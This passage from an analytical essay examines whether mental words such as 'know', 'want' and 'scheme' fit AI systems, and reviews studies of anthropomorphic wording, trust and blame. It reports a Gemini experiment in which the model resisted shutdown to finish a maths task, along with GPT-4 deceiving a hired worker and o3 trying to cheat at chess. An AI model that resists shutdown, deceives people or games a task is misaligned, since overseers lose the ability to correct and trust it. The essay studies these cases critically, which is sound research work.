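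A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. On this view, Gemini did reason that way, and clear instructions merely outweighed the reasoning. The commenter argued that adding an instruction for every such case will not work for long, especially once developers train models on longer tasks. A reply distinguished resisting shutdown to finish one particular task from a general tendency, produced by training, to preserve oneself. The experiment shows at most resistance for the sake of a task, and gives no additional evidence of the general tendency.

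Both commenters could predict every figure in the table. They disagree about future models. This experiment cannot settle that disagreement because the goal the model was protecting came from an instruction, and another instruction could cancel it. A more informative experiment would give a model a goal through training and test whether it protects that goal when nobody has mentioned it.

### What researchers learned from chimpanzees

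Some of the trouble comes from how researchers have looked for such motives. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, as though she had invented a name for it.

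The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. He recorded Nim's sessions with his trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it. Nim's longest "sentence", of sixteen signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange with almost no grammar. Terrace's more mundane explanation was that the chimpanzees had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted. Nobody had ruled this out, because nobody had calculated how often a striking combination like "water bird" would occur by chance.

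Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in work on scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories, and mental terms that the results do not justify. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74 per cent of games. They accept this as evidence of cheating, but the study also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, and these could just be bad moves.

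Their most useful suggestion is to retell the same story without the frightening details. Suppose we instruct a model to recommend dessert A and also tell it that dessert B is better. If its answers waver between the two, nobody will say it is scheming. They argue that many reports of scheming also describe a conflict between two instructions, but in a more alarming story.

The dessert comparison is an imperfect match for the shutdown experiment, since recommending one dessert does not stop the model from doing anything else. A closer control would interrupt the maths harmlessly, perhaps by telling the model to stop and translate a letter instead. If the model resisted that just as often, it would be protecting its task, but if it resisted only shutdown, the survival explanation would be more plausible. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version provides part of this test by placing the shutdown after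 the maths, which keeps the shutdown but removes the interruption.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to the claim that models "know" when someone is testing them. In the study they discuss, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. They say this no more shows awareness of being tested than sorting indoor from outdoor photographs shows that a program knows whether its own computer is indoors. The objection fits that study better than it fits the shutdown experiment, where Gemini suggested, without being asked, that its own situation might be a trick.

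They do use some mental words. They write that a model which gave wrong answers on instruction "clearly knows the answer", because it gave the right one under other instructions. This is a good example of what they are asking for, since a control condition supports the word. The comparison with apes is too pessimistic in one respect. Researchers can put a language model through the same situation a thousand times in an afternoon with one detail changed, which nobody could have done with Washoe and her first swan. But changing a detail can reveal a difference in behaviour without explaining it.

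### Explanations that predicted something new

Some intentional explanations have passed tests that they could have failed. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded from Gemini's behaviour that it wanted to finish its task, and the instructions they wrote on that basis worked on two models from a different company. Marks and colleagues found that asking what sort of person would write insecure code correctly predicts which training makes a model malicious.

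In its first month running the shop, Claudius gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked and gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic attributed this partly to its training as a helpful assistant. A December update to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described a second phase with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. The shop did much better, so poor tools had explained some of the earlier losses. But staff who tried to exploit Claudius still could, and Anthropic blamed the "same eagerness to please".

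Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model. Cash's messages stressed discipline and high profit margins. If we had predicted its decisions from these messages, we would have expected it to refuse most requests to treat customers leniently. We would have expected the opposite from the eagerness to please that Claudius had already shown. Cash approved about eight times as many of these requests as it denied. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after its arrival, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

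This supports describing models by traits that show up in their conduct and make sense given their training, but it is only modest evidence of a stable preference. Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions over the same period, all the models came from one company, and nobody published a forecast of Cash's decisions beforehand. The models might also be agreeing with whatever the last message proposed, rather than being eager to please. To test this, someone could have a customer insist on paying more than the asking price for a plainly mistaken reason. A shopkeeper who wants to please him would point out the mistake, while one that merely agrees would take the money.

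### Conditions under which these explanations fail

According to Dennett, the intentional stance can fail when we don't know what information or goals a system has. We usually learn what people know and want by asking them, remembering what they said before, or watching them work. These methods are less reliable with language models, which explains most of the failures above.

- **The model's account of itself is the only evidence.** A promise to deliver goods is worth something if the system can make deliveries, and a resolution to stop giving discounts is worth something if earlier resolutions have lasted. Otherwise, such statements mainly help us predict what the model will write next.
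- **The text looks like working, but the answer does not depend on it.** This is more likely when the question is easy for the model. Someone who wants to know can alter a step and see whether the answer changes.
- **The belief comes from another context.** A prompt may have given the model a part to play, or changed what it takes to be true. A belief that we ascribed in one conversation then needs checking again in the next.
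- **The model has conflicting goals and nothing ranks them.** Knowing both goals will not tell us which will win, and a slight change of wording may decide it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda could predict compliance almost perfectly once they had stated the ranking.
- **The situation differs from those in training.** The model that learned corridors from correct records solved four in five of them, so we might have said that it knew how to search a maze. It solved none of the 1,000 caves, which a system that had learned the search method could have handled. As with other failures to generalise, this counts against the ability we ascribed and leaves narrower descriptions standing.

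An explanation may also fit everything observed only because nobody has tested a case where a rival explanation predicts something different. For example, a model might resist shutdown because it wants to survive or because it wants to finish its maths. Letting the model finish the maths before shutting it down separated the two explanations, because only a model that wants to survive would still be expected to resist.

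## What intentional wording does to people, 1966 to 2026

An intentional explanation can predict a machine's behaviour well and still give hearers a false idea of the machine, or predict it badly without fooling anyone, so researchers have to study the hearers to find out whether the wording misleads. Dijkstra thought that words such as "know" and "want" carry human connotations whether we like it or not, but he relied mostly on his own experience. Others have since tested parts of his claim by experiment.

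### ELIZA and the polite computer users

The best-known case, the program ELIZA that Weizenbaum published in 1966, involves hardly any description of a machine. ELIZA searched each sentence the user typed for a keyword, found a stored pattern that fitted, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and built a reply from the pieces. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "please go on". Weizenbaum cast it as a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem ignorant without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats.

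Ten years later, Weizenbaum wrote that people had quickly become emotionally involved with the program. Some psychiatrists thought it could grow into an almost automatic form of therapy, and other people believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Freire and colleagues define the "ELIZA effect" as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. They report that Cappelen and Dever think the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts with a recent language model. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance may simply strengthen the effect.

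Weizenbaum's reports are anecdotes, and Mallory doubts that they show delusion. They are also much better evidence about the effects of talking with a program than about the effects of describing one in intentional terms. His users' exchanges with the program would have been the same if Weizenbaum had avoided saying that it understood anyone.

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University studied such reactions in experiments. In one, a computer taught people some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance, and those who did so on the same computer gave more positive ratings than those who used another computer or pencil and paper. Afterwards they denied having been polite to it. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) sums up this work as showing that people readily apply social rules to computers even when they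 know the computers are artificial. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found a similar gap with newer systems. Users consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to these systems while acknowledging that the systems lacked them.

People who call intentional language harmless often say that nobody means it literally. The Stanford experiments weaken this defence, because people may act on an attitude they sincerely deny having. But the experiments do not show that the wording caused the behaviour. People can also be polite to a computer out of habit, without any false expectations of it. To show that the wording does harm, researchers would have to find people trusting a machine too much, for example, or blaming the wrong party, and then show that different wording would have changed this.

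### Changing only the words

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of whether human-sounding descriptions make people trust a product. The researchers invented sixteen products, including a shopping assistant and a system for diagnosing skin problems, and wrote a human-sounding description and a plain one for each. They showed 954 people pairs of similar products, randomly choosing which product in each pair got its human-sounding description and which got its plain one. Participants chose the product they would trust more, or the one they thought would give its users better output.

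People chose a product only slightly more often when its description used human-sounding words, though we would expect a clear preference if such words produce trust. On personal trust, they chose the human-sounding description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51.0 per cent, and on the quality of output they chose it in 50.9 per cent. If we treat the choices as independent, the true figure for personal trust probably lies between 49.6 and 52.4 per cent.

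The exceptions were recommendation systems and personal assistants, where the human-sounding versions did better, and drones, where they did worse in the first of two studies. People aged 61 to 65 also strongly preferred the human-sounding versions. Inie and colleagues made so many comparisons that a few would probably look significant by chance, so these results need repeating. The method could also miss a small effect. For example, one participant said he would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people, and someone with that view would probably choose the freight vehicle whatever its description. Also, only some of the descriptions used words such as "know" and "decide", while others mentioned neurons or the program telling users things.

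For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked American participants similar questions about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages taken from news articles, press releases and reports. The researchers had edited the texts into two versions with the same content. In one version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A second pair of texts described the systems that recommend films and products.

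After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, they had 815 responses. They measured changes of opinion on thirteen points, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on twelve points and was inconclusive on the thirteenth. For language models alone, it favoured little or no effect on seven, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, whether AI will equal human teachers. The human-sounding text about language models also did not lead people to describe a chatbot in more human terms.

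A text's claims about AI mattered far more than whether it used human-sounding words. Ninety-seven of the participants read articles about catastrophic risks instead, and after one sitting they came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated that the answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if the reading had changed people's opinions than if it had not.

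This is the best evidence that the wording is harmless, but it covers only one sitting, and Hou and colleagues note that small effects could build up over years of reading. None of their thirteen points covered whether the system understands anything or has beliefs. A reader could wrongly conclude that language models think much as people do and still give the same answer about the future of teaching.

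### Who gets the blame

Outside AI, small changes of wording can affect blame. In an experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, people read about a restaurant fire involving a Mrs Smith. They blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, when they read that "she toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled".

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes a similar study, in which a program called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous cure for the common cold. In one version, the program "tried to provide" good advice "based on what it knew" about users. In the other, it "was designed to provide" such advice, based on the company's data. The two wordings roughly match Dennett's intentional stance and design stance. The table shows how much responsibility 122 students assigned to each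 party, on a scale up to 100.

| Party | "Tried" and "knew" | "Was designed to" |
|---|---|---|
| The program | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages barely differ, but the students disagreed strongly, and their most common ratings for the program were 0, 50 and 100. Petersen and Almor found that students with little experience of AI held the program more responsible after reading the first version, while more experienced students did not. If experience made no difference to the effect of wording, a result this strong would turn up about three times in a hundred. They also concluded that the first version reduced how responsible students held the company, but this conclusion depends on their statistical model, because the company's average rating was slightly higher in that version.

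The two versions also differed in order as well as in their mental words. The first began with the program and the second with the company, which alone could affect whom readers blame. Experiments on robots have been no more consistent. Factory workers found a robot more humanlike when a text named it Paul and described how it "waits patiently" during lunch, but the researchers could not repeat the result with technology students and a somewhat different method. In a dissertation, Petersen (2025) reports that wording which presents AI systems as agents can increase their perceived responsibility for both good and bad outcomes. Such wording also made it easier for people to read sentences in which an AI system is the subject of a verb that normally needs a living subject. Readers might not notice such an effect, and a questionnaire about their opinions could easily fail to detect it.

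How researchers ask about blame also affects the results. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* describes a study in which people who saw an AI system as humanlike blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Blaming a machine therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the blame people assign to its maker, though it may in court, where somebody has to divide the damages.

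People may also be reluctant to let a machine take the blame once somebody gets hurt. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans about Jarvis, described as a man, a company or a robot, who spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In some versions people fell seriously ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. When Jarvis was a robot that knew of the danger, participants blamed it slightly less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer's favourite explanation, which they offer only tentatively, is that real victims make people look for a responsible human. If they are right, describing a robot as knowing what it did may not protect the company much when people are hurt.

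### How a product talks

Inie et al. and Hou et al. deliberately tested only descriptions of AI systems, the way a journalist might write that a chatbot understands its users. Their results do not show that a humanlike design is harmless. A chatbot with such a design writes "I understand" itself, and people may spend hours a day with it.

*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites research in which people saw a system as more conscious if its text included phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone or references to its own past. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, cite a finding that reading as few as three answers from a language model leads people to ascribe more mental capacities to it. They also cite studies in which people trusted a self-driving car more if it had a name, a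 gender and a voice, although these features did not improve its driving.

Not every change to a product has such effects. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. People noticed the extra functions, but this did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent, humanlike or trustworthy. The study tested signs of capability, not a warmer manner or a human voice.

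On this evidence, how a system talks probably affects people more than how others talk about it. The comparison is indirect, because the experiments used different systems and asked different questions.

### How literally people mean it

Stuart and Kneer also used their story about Jarvis to test whether people are speaking only figuratively when they say that a robot "knew" something. Participants rated, on one screen, how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that he "knew" about it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If people use "know" loosely for robots, they should prefer the quotation marks or "had information" when Jarvis is a robot but not when he is a man. The participants showed no such preference.

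This suggests that many people do not have a separate, weaker meaning in mind. But half of the stories already stated that Jarvis knew and described the robot as able to make its own decisions. Someone who agreed that it knew may only have been accepting the story. Participants could also agree with all four statements, so nobody had to choose between them.

Surveys about consciousness ask about a much stronger claim. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a study in which 300 people in the US rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some). The University of Waterloo announced that most people think AI is conscious. Two thirds had chosen a number above 1. A Polish survey of 1,736 people, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, used a similar scale and put the figure at 74 per cent.

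These figures are weaker evidence that people believe ChatGPT is conscious than they seem, because someone who is almost certain that it feels nothing might still choose 5. When Colombatto and colleagues repeated the question with 410 people in 2024, 57 per cent chose a number above 1, but the median answer was 6, which hardly indicates a belief that the program is conscious.

The Global Dialogues survey of 2025 asked people directly whether they had ever believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, about a third of its more than 3,000 participants, in seventy countries, said they had. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than others, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea. People seemed to respond less to statements of empathy than to signs of adaptation, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question. Some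 participants may have been reporting only a passing thought, but too many said yes to claim that nobody who talks about AI as having a mind means it literally.

Some people act on the belief to their own detriment. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine sought legal representation for LaMDA. He also published conversations in which the model wrote that it was aware of its existence and felt happy or sad at times. He lost his job, and Google and the scientific community rejected his claim that LaMDA was sentient. Readers of a novel keep an ironic distance from its characters, but Lemoine acted as though LaMDA had interests to protect. He knew far more about such systems than most users do, so technical knowledge does not always prevent this belief.

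Experience with AI may have opposing effects. Petersen and Almor found that wording had less effect on people with more experience of AI. Yet Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that people who used tools like ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to them. Knowing about a system may help people discount what others say about it, while long conversations may make its own words more persuasive. Alternatively, people who already think a chatbot might be conscious may talk to it more.

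### The attributions that go with trust

Believing that ChatGPT feels something does not seem to make people follow its advice. Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 participants forty questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, participants saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken the test earlier, which let the researchers control how good it was.

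Participants changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases where the advice disagreed with it. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to follow its advice, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1). Those who ascribed more emotion to it also took slightly less advice. But those who ascribed more intelligence to it, including knowledge, memory and reasoning, were much more likely to follow its advice. On average, participants rated ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for feelings and emotions.

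Anyone worried that people rely too much on chatbots should therefore worry more about "it knows" than "it feels", even though "it feels" sounds like the wilder claim. Mao and colleagues' findings are compatible with this. After controlling for how intelligent an assistant seemed, they found that people who saw it as more humanlike thought it more benevolent, but not reliably more able or more honest.

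These are correlations, and ascribing intelligence may not have caused the trust. Someone who has often had correct answers from ChatGPT has a good reason both to call it knowledgeable and to take its advice. Taking the advice also did no harm in this experiment. The advice was right 62.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' own first answers, so their scores hardly changed. Trusting a program is dangerous when it is much less reliable than its user supposes, and this experiment did not include such cases.

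### Borrowed words among researchers

Researchers hear these words more often than anyone. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, argue that new sciences borrow vocabulary from neighbouring fields, and misleading ideas come with it. McCarthy recalled in 1973 that he invented the name "artificial intelligence" while trying to raise money for a 1956 summer study. He had earlier agreed to call a collection of papers by the more cautious title "Automata Studies", and was terribly disappointed when the papers turned out to be about automata.

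AI researchers went on to borrow "learning", "memory" and "attention". In a language model, attention is a calculation of how much weight to give each word of the text. In psychology, it is how a person or animal prioritises the signals that matter for what they are doing. Meanwhile, psychologists and neuroscientists borrowed from computing, and now say that brains encode, store and retrieve information. Floridi and Nobre think each field has ended up with a distorted picture of its subject. They also wonder to what extent research comparing language learning in children and in language models is misguided.

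They support this with examples of vocabulary but do not measure how much research has gone wrong. A misleading word may also suggest a worthwhile comparison. A psychologist who compares a child with a language model because both "learn" may discover that the two learn quite differently, and so know more than someone who avoided the word.

The habit seems to be growing. Freire and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and Cheng, who found with an automated measure that sentences that make systems sound human were becoming more common in the abstracts of computer science papers. One such measure, AnthroScore, hides the name of a system in a sentence and calculates whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". When Myra Cheng and colleagues introduced AnthroScore in 2024, they reported that news headlines scored higher than the research papers they covered. These measures don't show what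 readers come to believe.

Floridi and Nobre expect attempts to reform the language to fail, but are not gloomy about it. We still say that the sun rises, though hardly anyone thinks it goes round the earth. James Watt measured his steam engines in horsepower to show customers how they compared with horses, and nobody now takes the word literally. The comparison works well for "attention", which has an exact definition in a language model just as horsepower has in engineering, but less well for "understands", which has none. A language model can also tell its users that it understands, whereas an engine can't make claims about itself.

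### Seeing people as language models

Floridi and Nobre worry about scientists who describe the brain as a computer. Capraro thinks ordinary people may begin to make a similar mistake about themselves. He calls it LLMorphism, the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. People may come to believe this because such models can talk like people. The terms used to describe the models make this easier, since someone who misremembers a name can now say that she "hallucinated" it, and someone who repeats his father's opinions can attribute them to his "training data".

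Capraro accepts some comparisons between people and AI systems, since people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. He thinks it is a mistake to treat similar sentences as proof of similar thinking and to forget that people have bodies, feelings and obligations. He gives the example of a doctor who focuses too much on what patients say and misses what their faces and posture show. A fluent patient might then seem healthier than he is. Managers who see employees as producers of text might also find it more natural to replace them.

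He presents these consequences as hypotheses and says there is not yet any direct evidence of how common the belief is or what effects it has. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a study in which exposure to language models changed how people saw their own minds and which qualities they considered uniquely human. That makes his proposal more plausible, but people could change their list of uniquely human qualities without concluding that they think like a chatbot. For example, someone who no longer considers writing good essays uniquely human may just put more weight on friendship.

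### What plainer wording costs

Several organisations and researchers have advised writers to avoid language that makes AI sound human. In 2023 the Associated Press told journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems. Freire and colleagues want researchers to make themselves the subject of the sentence. Researchers would write that they observed ChatGPT's outputs reaching scores similar to those of humans on a test, rather than that ChatGPT performs at a human level on it. This wording is clumsier but more exact, because a test score does not establish a general ability. Freire and colleagues would still allow mental words as shorthand if writers make clear how much they mean by them.

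A replacement word is often hard to find. Critics of "hallucination" object that it suggests the program perceives things. They have proposed "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit" instead, but each has connotations of its own. "Confabulation", for example, comes from the study of people who sincerely report false memories. It is usually easier to say what happened, for example, that the program cited an article that does not exist.

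Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, thinks that human-sounding wording may be harmless in conversation but can blur responsibility in legislation, where tools are said to "make" consequential decisions. Yet plainer wording doesn't necessarily make it clear who is responsible. In Petersen and Almor's plainer story, a dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and readers learn no more about the company's part in it than they would from "Dr. A.I. made an error". A lawmaker who wants the company to answer for the advice has to name the company, and she can do that even if she also writes that the program knew the patients' symptoms.

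Avoiding mental words can also make a system harder to predict. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that we can predict what ChatGPT will say by thinking of it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with suitable beliefs and goals. A user who refused to think of it this way would need another method, and most users don't have one.

Avoiding mental words does the most harm when those words would convey a warning. Suppose an operator learns only that a model produced a command that renamed its shutdown file. She might protect that file and think the problem solved. If she learns that the model was trying to finish its task and treated the shutdown as an obstacle, she will expect it to find other ways around, and she may see that letting it finish first could help. We could give the same warning without mental words by saying that the model tends to produce commands that prevent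 a shutdown when it would interrupt a task, and may produce different commands if the first ones fail. But that is long, and a writer would be unlikely to think of it without first asking what the model was trying to do.

Hou and colleagues could change the wording of their texts without changing the content because the texts mainly explained how the systems work. An editor who cuts "was trying to" from a report about shutdown also removes a prediction about what the system will do. The wrong mental word can do as much harm. "It wanted to survive" would lead the operator to expect resistance even after the task was done, and Gemini showed none. An editor could change "schemed to survive" in a headline about an AI to "blocked its own shutdown to finish a maths task". Readers would still get the warning, without a motive that the experiment gave no reason to believe in.
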